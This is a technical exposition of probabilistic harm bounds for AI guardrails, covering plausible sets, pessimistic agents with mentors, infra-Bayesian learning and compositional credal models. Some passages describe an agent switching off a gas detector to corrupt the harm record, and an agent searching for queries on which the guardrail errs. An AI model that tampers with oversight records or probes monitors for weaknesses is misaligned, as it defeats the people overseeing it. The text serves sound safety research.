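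Proposition 4.5 uses a plausible set instead. To define it, rank the theories by posterior weight and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The theory in place n belongs to the set if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

To be in the set, a theory must thus have at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The highest-ranked theory always qualifies, and if one theory fails, so do all those below it. The set is finite for any α above 0, because each new member multiplies the set's total weight by at least 1/(1 − α), and that total cannot exceed 1. With α = 0.03 and a leading weight of 0.90, the set contains at most four theories, even if infinitely many are ranked.

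The harm bound is the highest harm probability in the set. If α is below δP*, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.4). With that probability, the true theory's weight never falls below δP*, so it stays above α. Any theory with a weight of at least α is in the set, because the running total is at most 1. Whenever the true theory is in the set, the bound is at least the true harm probability.

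For the valve, the shares in the definition are 1 for A, 0.08/0.98 (about 0.082) for B, and 0.02 for C. Since each has a prior weight of 1/3, α must be below δ/3.

| δ | α | Plausible set | Bound from the set | Bound from Proposition 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | A | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | A, B | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | A, B, C | 0.60 | 3.6 (no information) |

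At δ = 0.10, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 lets the valve open if it uses the plausible set, but not if it uses Proposition 4.3. At δ = 0.05, it keeps the valve shut under either bound. For any δ up to 0.06, α has to be below 0.02, so theory C is in the set. A designer who demands more than 94 per cent confidence that the set will never exclude the true theory must therefore keep the valve shut, although the same evidence allows it to open at 90 per cent confidence.

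If the gauge is stuck, the true probability is 0.60, so the bounds of 0.05 and 0.36 at δ = 0.10 are both too low. This failure falls within the 10 per cent chance of error that the designer accepted. The bound from the plausible set jumps from 0.60 to 0.05 when theory C drops out, while the bound from Proposition 4.3 falls gradually as the weight of C declines.

Both bounds hold for all times and all actions at once. The designer accepts the risk δ only once, because the proof depends on whether the truth is in the set, not on the particular action. If the posterior is exact, an agent that tries 10,000 variants of a plan to find one whose danger the guardrail underestimates is no more likely to succeed than an agent that tries one. But if the truth does leave the set, the bound may be wrong for many actions at the same time.

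### The unknown prior weight of the truth

The condition α < δP* depends on P*, the prior weight of the true theory. The designer knows the prior weight of every theory but not which one is true, and so may not know P*. If all theories have equal weight, P* is the same whichever one is true. With three theories it is 1/3. With 1,000 it is 0.001, so α must be below 0.0001 at δ = 0.10.

With such a small α, if one theory has nearly all the weight, a rival stays in the set until it is about 10,000 times less probable, compared with about 30 times for α = 0.03. The extra evidence needed to exclude the rival is modest if the observations distinguish the theories. In the example of the fair coin and a rival that gives heads a probability of 0.6, the rival drops out after about 170 tosses on average at α = 0.03 and about 450 at α = 0.0001.

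An uneven prior is harder to handle. For a fixed α, the chance that the true theory ever leaves the set is at most α/P*, so the guarantee is weaker when the prior gives the true theory a low probability. The table uses α = 0.001.

| Prior weight of the true theory | Highest chance that it ever leaves the set |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 per cent |
| 0.01 | 10 per cent |
| 0.001 or less | No guarantee |

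The weakest protection is therefore against dangers that the designer considered far-fetched, which are also the dangers for which a guardrail is most useful.

If the list of theories is finite, the designer can use the smallest prior weight as P* and accept a wide set, but an infinite list has no smallest weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a list of all computer programs of a certain kind, with prior weights that halve for each additional bit of program length. A true theory 100 bits long would have a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth, but say they have no general guidance on how to estimate that weight.

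A designer can avoid the problem if they trust the prior as a description of how likely each theory is. A theory with prior weight P is true with probability P, and if it is true, it leaves the set with probability at most α/P. The chance that it is both true and leaves the set is therefore at most α, whatever P is. For a list of K theories, the overall chance of losing the truth is at most Kα, however uneven the prior. With 1,000 theories and α = 0.0001, this is again at most 10 per cent. But this bound is on an average over theories, so the chance of losing a particular theory when it is true can be higher.

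Cohen and colleagues also suggest collecting data first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each observation rules out half of the remaining theories, ten observations raise the weight of the truth from 0.001 to nearly 1. The gain is much smaller if each observation rules out only one rival, which happens when one rival disagrees with the truth only about the first observation, another only about the second, and so on. The method can also lower the weight of the truth. If the gauge is stuck and the engineers restart with the posterior weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, theory C starts at 0.02, and α must be below 0.002 to protect it at δ = 0.10.

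### Pessimistic agents and imitators

The same proof appeared earlier in work on agents that choose their own actions. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that learns from rewards and maximises its expected reward under the worst of its plausible world models. To select the plausible models, the agent ranks all its models by posterior weight and adds them to a set, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a number β. In the valve example, the set contains A and B when β = 0.95 and all three models when β = 0.99.

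If β = 1 − α, Cohen and Hutter's set always includes a true theory with a weight above α, so the supermartingale argument covers both rules. The share rule's set is never larger than theirs and can be much smaller. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each. With α = 0.05, the share rule keeps only the leading theory, while the β rule also includes about 450 of the others to bring the total weight above 0.95. Each unnecessary theory in the set might predict a high probability of harm and so raise the harm bound.

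Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a catastrophe that nobody has thought to define. For any such event E, within limits on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened, they construct a pessimistic twin of the true world model. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. As long as E has not happened, the data cannot distinguish the two models, and the ratio of their posterior weights stays at the ratio of their priors. If the twin is in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another plan or hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a human. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

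(1 − β) ÷ (prior weight of the twin).

If the twin's prior weight is 0.001 and β = 0.9999, this is 10 per cent. Cohen and Hutter summarise the result as "pessimists respect precedent".

The construction explains why a cautious guardrail can also become useless. If the list of theories contains a twin for every untried action, then the worst case for each is a disaster, and no amount of data from other actions will change this. A list of only three theories about a gauge contains no such twins, so it avoids this overcaution but gives no protection against unprecedented events. Cohen and Hutter rely on the mentor to avoid this problem. The mentor takes actions that the agent would avoid, and when nothing bad follows, the twins for those actions lose their weight. The agent's expected reward eventually equals or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to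 zero. Bengio and colleagues name such a mentor as a possible remedy for their guardrail, but they have not proved a limit on its overcaution.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda then applied the idea to a system that imitates a human demonstrator, and introduced the share rule that Bengio and colleagues later adopted. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if there are two actions and three plausible models give the first one probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, they give the second one 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The imitator then takes the first action with probability 0.2, takes the second with probability 0.5, and asks with probability 0.3.

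In a toy simulation, the demonstrator chose restaurants for the demanding clients of a travel agency. The imitator started with about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A system with a tiny α can therefore still be useful if the data quickly separate the models. The proven limit on queries is too loose to show this, because it grows with 1/α³, which is 10⁴² here.

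### Does the bound become tight?

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, all the models in their set eventually agree with the truth about future observations. If harm is among the observations, the highest harm probability in the set therefore approaches the true one for the kinds of action the agent keeps taking.

A vetoed action, by contrast, produces no observations. If the valve stays shut, only the gauge's log can separate the three theories, and only if they give different probabilities to its readings. Theories that give every reading the same probability but disagree about harm always keep the ratio of their prior weights, and the highest of their harm estimates remains the bound as long as they all stay in the set. A wrong veto can therefore be permanent, while a wrong approval may produce evidence of the mistake.

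### A posterior with errors

The propositions require the exact posterior, and a neural network would supply only an approximation. The proof still works with a lower limit on α if the network's weights add up to 1 and each is within a factor of k of the exact weight. The network's weight for the truth is then at least δP*/k with probability 1 − δ, so setting α below δP*/k keeps the truth in the set. For the valve at δ = 0.10, an error factor of 2 lowers the limit on α from 0.033 to 0.017. Theory C then joins the set if its estimated weight is close to the exact 0.02, and the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.60. Training a network to be accurate on average doesn't guarantee that its weight for every theory is within a factor of k of the exact one.

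Bengio argues that safety could improve with computing power and would not need unlimited data. The argument applies to Propositions 4.3 and 4.5, which hold for any amount of data, but not to Proposition 3.3, which needs N observations however much computation is available.

In their 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues prove that if training converges to the posterior, a network's confident mistakes become ever rarer among the queries that the deployed system receives. A confident mistake is, for instance, a network estimate below 0.05 when the posterior gives more than 0.10. After any finite amount of training, some queries that cause such mistakes may remain, and the argument does not cover adversarial queries. An agent that looks for mistakes in the guardrail would submit exactly these queries, so the exact posterior's protection against agents that try many variants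 of a plan does not carry over to the network.

### Harm that occurred and harm that somebody recorded

All these results assume that the data record harm accurately. Bengio and colleagues consider the case where an agent can interfere with the record. In one theory, the harm variable equals 1 when harm has occurred. A second theory is the same except that the variable equals 1 when the recording system reports harm.

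While the recording system works, both theories describe the data perfectly, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. More data of this kind will never favour the theory about actual harm. A guardrail that followed only the most probable theory might therefore guard against records of harm rather than harm itself.

Suppose the theory about occurrence has a prior weight of 0.05 and the theory about records has 0.95. An agent proposes to switch off the plant's gas detector and then open the valve. Under the first theory, this causes harm with probability 0.60. Under the second, the probability is 0.001, since a detector that is off will report nothing. The posterior average is about 0.031, so a guardrail that compares the average with a threshold of 0.10 allows the plan. If α is small enough, the plausible set contains both theories and the bound is 0.60, so a guardrail that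 uses the bound rejects the plan.

The proof for dependent data applies to both theories here because both describe the observations correctly until the recording system first fails. For each theory, the posterior weight stays at least δ times the prior weight with probability at least 1 − δ. To keep the theory about occurrence in the set at δ = 0.10, α has to be below 0.005. Bengio and colleagues conclude that as α approaches 0, the probability that the set contains both theories until the first failure approaches 1. If tampering with the record is also a harm in itself under the theory about occurrence, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, whenever it comes.

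After a successful attempt, the data lower the weight of the theory about occurrence, which is the correct one. Suppose the detector is off and the agent opens the valve three times, with no harm recorded. Each record of no harm has a probability of 0.4 under the theory about occurrence and 0.999 under the theory about records, so the weight of the theory about occurrence falls from 0.05 to about 0.003. This is below α = 0.004, so the theory leaves the set. The bound for the next opening is then 0.001, although the true probability of harm is still 0.60.

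## Proofs when the true world is not among the hypotheses

The harm bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among the learner's hypotheses. A learner that is smaller than the world it models can rarely meet this condition. If the true theory is missing, Bayes' rule still produces a confident posterior, which can settle on a theory that badly underestimates a rare danger. Infra-Bayesianism requires only that some hypothesis be correct about the parts of the world it describes.

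### Why the list leaves out the truth

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it, so no agent could work with a list of theories long enough to contain an exact account of physics. An agent can work with approximate theories, but these are often accurate only in particular regions. A theory of the chemical plant may predict the pressure well on normal days and badly during a fire.

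Other agents cause a further difficulty, which Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* with two players, Alice and Bob. Suppose each assumes that a program can compute the other's strategy in one second per move. Alice may need more than a second per move to do well against all such strategies, which puts her own strategy outside the class Bob considers and makes his assumption false. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and nobody has yet found a general and natural class of strategies that includes one that learns to do best against the others in the class. A guardrail is in Bob's position if the agent it monitors has as much computing power as it does and adapts to its verdicts.

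### Where Bayes' rule ends up

When the truth is on the list, its relative entropy from itself is zero, and every rival loses weight to it. When the truth is missing, let D₁ and D₂ be the relative entropies of the truth from two theories on the list. Each independent observation then changes the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior weights, in favour of theory 1, by an average of

Σ p(z) ln(q₁(z) ÷ q₂(z)) = D₂ − D₁,

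where p is the true distribution and q₁ and q₂ are the theories' distributions. The theory with the smaller relative entropy gains. The statistician Robert Berk studied this limit in 1966, and Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result survives in this form: the combined weight of the theories nearest to the truth tends to 1.

When two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior can still concentrate on one of them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories give heads a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, and both start out equally probable. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by 100 or more about a third of the time, and a difference of 100 gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one theory. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call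 such posteriors "confidently wrong" in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

### A danger that no theory can express

Suppose a guardrail has two theories about an action. One puts the probability of harm at 1 per cent in every context, and the other puts it at 10 per cent. The true probability is 1 per cent in ordinary contexts, which make up 99 per cent of the data, and 40 per cent in a rare context, such as when workers are draining a neighbouring tank.

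An average batch of 100 observations contains 99 ordinary ones and one from the rare context. Each ordinary observation raises the log-odds of the 1 per cent theory by about 0.071 on average, and the rare one lowers them by about 0.86. The net gain is 6.2, so a typical batch multiplies the odds by about 490. The posterior would settle on the 10 per cent theory instead only if the rare context made up more than about 7.6 per cent of the data.

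The bound cannot exceed 0.10 for any choice of plausible set, because no theory gives a higher probability of harm. More data makes the bound worse, because once the 10 per cent theory drops out of the set, the bound falls to 0.01, a fortieth of the true probability in the rare context. This is also below the true long-run rate of harm, which is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0139.

A third theory, with a probability of 40 per cent in the rare context and 1 per cent elsewhere, would fix the guardrail quickly. Even if the new theory started with a thousandth of the weight of the 1 per cent theory, it would overtake that theory after about 590 observations on average. The guardrail fails because none of its theories includes the exception, even though the exception appears in the data.

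### Does the Bayesian bound fail gracefully?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the paper by Bengio and colleagues, argues that the bound has "no graceful degradation" when realizability fails. It also argues that nobody can check realizability independently. To verify that the list contains a theory that is accurate about harm wherever the system operates, engineers would have to establish that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem they wanted the bound to solve.

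The theorem as Bengio and colleagues state it does give no guarantee without realizability, but a version of its proof tolerates small errors for a limited time. Suppose no theory is exactly true, but one of them gives every possible observation at least 1/(1 + ε) times its true probability. The expected inverse of that theory's posterior weight can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + ε with each observation. The probability that its weight falls below δ times its prior weight within n observations is therefore at most

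δ(1 + ε)ⁿ.

With δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.001, this is 27 per cent after 1,000 observations, and after about 2,300 there is no guarantee. The theory must also be nearly right about the probability of harm from the proposed action. In the rare context, the 1 per cent theory puts that probability at a fortieth of its true value, so ε would have to be 39.

The objection about checking is harder to answer. Engineers can test a theory against the contexts in their data, but those data contain few examples of the dangers they most need to rule out.

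### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A credal hypothesis for the same action could give harm a probability of at most 2 per cent in ordinary contexts and any probability from 0 to 1 in the rare context. This hypothesis is true, although it does not describe the rare context. The table compares the bounds, and its last row assumes that the credal hypothesis also fixes the share of rare contexts at 1 per cent.

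| Context | True probability of harm | Bound from the 1 per cent theory | Bound from both theories | Bound from the credal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rare | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Average over all contexts | 0.0139 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0298 |

In the rare context, the bound of 1 is valid but useless as an estimate, because it would be the same for any action. It does make the guardrail block the action there, which rules the action out in about 1 per cent of cases. Without the assumption about how often the rare context occurs, the worst case would be that it always occurs, and the average bound would also be 1.

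Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that uses hypotheses of this kind. A policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from everything that has happened so far. A law assigns to each policy a credal set of distributions over whole histories of actions and observations. An ordinary theory is a law whose credal sets each contain one distribution. Because a law depends on the policy and not only on the actions taken, it can describe people who respond to what they expect, such as operators who stop reading the gauge because they trust the guardrail.

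The expected loss of a policy under a law is the highest expected loss that any distribution in its credal set gives. The policy's regret under the law is this loss minus the lowest loss that any policy could achieve under the same law. Finally, each law gets a prior weight, and the infra-regret of a policy is its average regret:

infra-regret = sum over all laws of (prior weight × regret under that law).

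For example, suppose harm is a loss of 10, keeping the valve shut is a loss of 1 from lost production, and opening it without harm is a loss of 0. Opening the valve causes harm with probability at most 0.02 under a mild law and at most 0.50 under a severe law.

| Policy | Worst expected loss, mild law | Worst expected loss, severe law | Regret, mild law | Regret, severe law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
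| Open the valve | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Keep it shut | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

With prior weights of 0.9 on the mild law and 0.1 on the severe one, the infra-regret is 0.40 for opening the valve and 0.72 for keeping it shut, so opening is better. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.80 for opening and 0.64 for keeping the valve shut, so keeping it shut is better. Infra-regret takes the worst case within each law but averages over the laws using the prior, so the danger under the severe law can be outweighed if that law has a low weight, just as the danger under a theory can be if the theory has a low posterior weight. A designer who distrusts the weights can use a credal set of priors over laws, or look for a policy with low regret under every law in the class.

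### An update that keeps the original plan

Updating each member of a credal set separately can make an agent abandon a plan that it approved earlier. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping account of the cases that the evidence has ruled out. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, each member of the set has a scaled probability distribution and an offset, and it values a plan at

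scale × expected payoff + offset.

The scale starts at 1 and the offset at 0. When evidence arrives, the update keeps only the part of each distribution that agrees with the evidence, without scaling it back up to a total of 1. It adds each member's expected payoff from the cases the evidence excludes to that member's offset. It then rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 has a lowest value of 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has a lowest value of 1. If the set has only one distribution, the result is Bayes' rule.

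Take again the draw from Ellsberg's urn in which an agent hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, must name its colour. A wrong name causes harm, and a yellow ball is harmless. Let the payoff be 1 without harm and 0 with it, and let p be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. Suppose the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. The offset is then the probability of yellow, 2/3 − p, and the two choices have the values

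black: p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3,

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, which can be as low as 1/3.

Both plans had the same worst cases before the announcement, so the agent keeps to its plan of naming black, and the rescaling does not change that choice.

If the urn contains no black balls, naming black now is certain to cause harm, so 2/3 is not the probability that this action is harmless. The updated value still counts the yellow balls, although the agent now knows that none of them was drawn. Counting them is the right way to judge a plan from the outset, but a guardrail that subtracted 2/3 from 1 would get 1/3, which is not a valid bound on the probability of harm from the present action.

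The same property makes the update hard to use for the valve, whose three theories fit the logged readings in the ratio 45:4:1. If no harm would have followed any other readings, the update multiplies each theory's harm probability by that theory's fit relative to the best theory. This gives 0.001 for theory A, 0.0044 for B and 0.0133 for C, so the worst case is 0.0133. If harm would have been certain after any other readings, the worst case is 0.60. The update can therefore avoid belief inertia, but how much weight it takes from the stuck-gauge theory depends on the payoffs of events that never happened, which the designer would have to specify.

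### How fast a learner can find a true law

The main theorems of infra-Bayesian learning concern bandits, which are repeated choices among options called arms, where the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it picks. In the setting of Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions. In each round, an imagined adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set and may take the whole history into account. After N rounds, the learner's regret is

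N × V − expected total reward,

where V is the best worst-case reward per round for someone who knows the credal sets but not what the adversary will do.

Kosoy gives the example of a city with a road to the beach, a road to the cinema and a third road that crosses both. Each day an algorithm sets the traffic lights. The expected total number of leisure trips is an unknown constant, but the split between the beach and the cinema can depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves, and drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration crosses a threshold. No fixed distribution describes this traffic, yet the algorithm's regret over N rounds grows only in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors. If the regret were 10√N, the average regret per round would be 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

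The theorem requires the credal sets to satisfy linear equations on expected outcomes, with coefficients that depend on a limited number D of unknown parameters. The regret also grows as the plane of permitted averages gets closer to only touching the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The angle between the plane and this edge is most favourable for a law that fixes one conditional probability and leaves everything else open, such as "harm has a fixed, unknown probability in ordinary contexts".

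The theorem does not cover inequalities such as "harm has a probability of at most 2 per cent". Kosoy reports that simple bandits whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds, and proves a lower bound for a related family. For that family in D dimensions, regret over N rounds can grow as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), which is N^0.9 for D = 21. The average regret per round then falls by only about a fifth each time the number of rounds increases tenfold.

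Appel and Kosoy allow any convex sets and replace Bayes' rule with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast when it lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the total wealth constant whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis would profit from any persistent error in the forecasts, but cannot end up with more than all the wealth. With K hypotheses, the total error relative to a true one therefore stays below ln(2K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Error here is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 10.6 over all rounds together. To keep the forecasts from being too optimistic, another bettor profits if they overstate the reward.

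The regret after T rounds or episodes then depends on how much reward the learner could lose by confusing hypotheses that its observations cannot yet distinguish. Appel and Kosoy prove that if this potential loss shrinks too slowly as the observations become more precise, no algorithm can keep the regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1. The table lists the resulting rates, without logarithmic factors.

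| Source | Setting | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear equations with D parameters | D²√T |
| Kosoy | The same, if hypotheses always differ by a minimum amount when confusing them would be costly | ln T |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear equations with D parameters | D√T |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes of H steps with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT) |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear equations, with arms and outcomes that form balls | √T |

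The result for episodes also covers inequalities, as long as the numbers of states and actions are finite. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is the first of these to run in polynomial time. They show that no learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of their problem.

Not every class of set-valued hypotheses is learnable. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers predictions that may list several labels. A prediction is correct if one of its labels is right and the true hypothesis permits them all. Depending on the class, the number of mistakes in N predictions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, in which case the learner may never improve.

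### Low regret does not protect a single action

A regret bound limits the total loss over many rounds. If harm counts as a loss of 1 and the best policy has a worst-case harm probability of 0.02, a regret of 10√N over N rounds permits 1,200 harmful outcomes in the first 10,000 rounds. That may be acceptable if the harm is a traffic delay, but not if it is a gas release.

The algorithms also explore in a way that a guardrail should not. Kosoy's algorithm acts on the hypothesis with the highest worst-case reward among those that the data have not excluded. If both the mild and the severe law about the valve are still possible, it opens the valve, because 0.2 is a smaller loss than 1. If the severe law is true, the learner finds out by causing harm. Kosoy and Pathak's learner starts with a small set of expected outcomes and enlarges it only when observations fall outside it, so a danger that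 has not yet appeared has no effect on the estimated worst case. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner doesn't need to know about possibilities that the adversary never uses. This is true when the goal is to limit regret, but a guardrail needs to know about those possibilities before the adversary first uses them.

The prediction market offers a way to bound the probability of harm from single actions, although Appel and Kosoy use it to bound regret. Their algorithm discards a hypothesis when its total error exceeds the limit, so with probability at least 1 − δ it never discards a true one. The highest upper probability of harm among the surviving hypotheses is then a valid bound for every action, if the list contained a true hypothesis at the start. The surviving hypotheses are the counterpart of the plausible set, with laws in place of theories.

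This approach can give a loose bound on harm. A list can contain several true laws at once, and a vacuous law, under which anything can happen, is always true. Including the vacuous law barely weakens the regret guarantee, because Appel and Kosoy's guarantee holds for every true law and so for the most informative one. But no data can exclude the vacuous law, so including it keeps the upper probability of harm at 1. Any other law that is true but loose also raises the harm bound, though by less. To get a useful bound, the designer has to leave the loose laws off the list, and must then be confident that one of the remaining, sharper laws is true.

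### Who guarantees a true and informative law?

Kosoy's reply to the problem of realizability is that the truth is outside the class, but the class probably contains a non-trivial law that coarsens the truth, meaning it describes the truth correctly but in less detail. One could start from a prior over all computable worlds, which favours simple worlds but cannot itself be computed, and replace each world with a manageable law that coarsens it. This makes it plausible that the class contains a suitable law, but the regret theorems assume this and do not prove it.

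Checking whether a proposed law is true can be as hard as finding the missing theory. Suppose engineers propose that the probability of harm is at most 2 per cent in every context. In 10,000 observations they should expect about 139 cases of harm, well under the 200 that the law allows, so the total gives them no reason to doubt it. But about 40 of those cases come from the 100 or so observations in the rare context, where the law allows at most 2 on average. The engineers will discover this only if they think to examine that context separately.

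Once the engineers know which context is exceptional, a Bayesian can use that knowledge too. With a separate uniform prior for the harm rate in the rare context, 40 cases of harm in 100 observations give a posterior predictive probability of 41/102, or about 0.40. This is much tighter than the credal hypothesis's bound of 1. The credal hypothesis does better when the engineers can identify the context but its harm rate is not stable, for instance because another agent controls what happens there. The past rate of 40% would then not help predict what that agent does next.

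Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot has this structure. Fixed probability distributions describe fairly well how the robot and objects move, but people's behaviour needs a set of distributions and may change in response to the robot. Engineers can test the part about objects in a laboratory, but they must still decide how wide the set for people should be. The objection about checking realizability also applies to that decision, although the claim to be checked is smaller than a complete theory of the household.

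## Proofs about credal world models built from parts

Appel and Kosoy's household robot needs fixed probabilities for objects and a wide credal set for people, so its world model has at least two parts. A Safeguarded AI model of a power grid would have many more parts, written by different teams. Somebody would then have to prove that a harm bound for the whole system holds for every distribution the combined model allows.

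ARIA's theory call lists three ways parts should combine. The behaviour of one system can set the parameters of another, two systems can run side by side and agree at a shared boundary, and a system can switch between modes such as normal running and emergency shutdown. In Dalrymple's thesis, the typical claim to prove is that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of B at a later time lies within a stated range.

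Claims of this form can be chained. Suppose one proof shows that a tank exceeds its pressure limit with probability at most 0.02, and another shows that a pipe leaks with probability at most 0.03 if the tank stays within the limit. The probability of a leak is then at most 0.05, however the two failures are related. With 100 parts and a bound of 0.001 for each, the same addition gives 0.1. Dalrymple's list of research questions includes how to build such global safety proofs from local ones in general. Adding the bounds doesn't account for what the parts have in common, and a tighter bound requires a model of how their uncertainties combine.

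### Chaining sets of distributions

The standard construction is the convex-powerset monad, in which each process returns a convex set of distributions over its outcomes. To chain two processes, we choose a distribution from the first process's set and, for each outcome it can produce, a distribution from the set that the second process returns for that outcome. We then average the second process's distributions, weighting each by the probability of its outcome under the first distribution. The set for the whole chain contains every average that can arise this way.

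For example, a reactor ends its first hour cold with probability 0.8 and hot with probability 0.2. In the second hour, the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.01 if the reactor is cold and between 0.1 and 0.3 if it is hot. The upper probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068.

In the version by Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2021), as in Kosoy and Appel's "homogeneous ultracontributions", probabilities can add up to less than 1 to allow for processes that never finish. If a set contains a distribution, it also contains every distribution with lower probabilities.

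Lowering probabilities cannot raise a maximum, so the upper probability of harm is unaffected. But the lower probability of every event becomes 0, so a guardrail can no longer get a useful harm bound by subtracting the lower probability of safety from 1. Modellers also have to treat harm as an outcome that ends the run. If a controller releases gas and then hangs, a model that records harm only at the end of the run leaves out the release.

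### Why the order of choices matters

Suppose one of two pumps has a loose fitting, and nobody knows which. A controller tosses a fair coin to decide which pump to run, and running the loose one causes a leak. A small program for this has three lines:

1. x = left or right, unknown (the loose pump)
2. z = left or right, by a fair coin (the running pump)
3. harm if x = z

In this order, the probability of harm is exactly 1/2, whichever pump is loose. In the convex-powerset monad, swapping lines 1 and 2 raises the upper probability of harm to 1, although the order should not matter because neither line uses the other's result. After the swap, x can have a different distribution for each result of the toss, so it can be "left" when the left pump runs and "right" when the right pump runs. The swapped program therefore describes a saboteur who loosens whichever pump is running, instead of a fitting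 that was already loose.

A monad is commutative if the order of independent steps never matters, and the pump example shows that this one is not. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) show that the problem extends beyond convex sets. They consider three rules for simplifying programs: independent lines can change places, a line whose result is never used can be added or removed, and a line that appears in both branches of an "if" can move in front of it. Applying these rules can turn the original pump program into one with a separate unknown for each result of the toss and an upper probability of harm of 1. A model that obeys all three rules therefore cannot distinguish the loose fitting from the saboteur.

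A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Write t + u for a fair coin toss between t and u, and t ⊕ u for an unknown choice between them. Suppose that the order of the two options doesn't matter in either operation, that choosing between two copies of the same thing changes nothing, and that coin tosses and unknown choices can change places. Then

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u.

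Every unknown choice would be a fair coin toss, which removes the uncertainty that credal sets are meant to represent.

### Giving each unknown a name

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming every unknown choice. Choices with the same name always have the same setting, while choices with different names can differ. A model is a table with one ordinary distribution for each combination of settings, and its credal set consists of the mixtures of these distributions.

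For the pumps, let x be the loose pump if the coin selects the left one, and y the loose pump if it selects the right one.

| x | y | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1/2 |
| Right | Right | 1/2 |
| Left | Right | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 |

If x and y share a name, only the first two rows are possible and the bound is 1/2. If they have different names, all four rows are possible and the bound is 1. All three rules for rewriting programs now hold, as long as independent parts use different names.

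Liell-Cock and Staton prove that chaining named models always gives a subset of the credal set that the convex powerset gives for the same chain. The harm bound from named models is therefore never looser, and it is tighter for the pumps. They also prove that treating any more programs as equal would either treat different credal sets as the same or break the rules for combining parts.

If modellers give two names to one shared unknown, the bound becomes looser but stays valid. The bound can be too low, however, if they give the same name to two unknowns that can differ. In the saboteur example, using a single name would give a bound of 1/2 when the true probability of harm could be 1.

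*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) implements the method as IMP, a small programming language embedded in Haskell. IMP rejects a program before it runs if two successive steps use the same name, because the modeller could mean either the same draw or a new draw from the same unknown source. The two branches of an "if" may share a name.

An unknown in a world model does not always widen the bound. In the Monty Hall game, one of IMP's examples, a car is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another with no car behind it, and the player may switch. Nobody knows which door the host prefers when both unpicked doors are empty, but IMP finds that switching wins with probability exactly 2/3, because it wins whenever the first pick was wrong.

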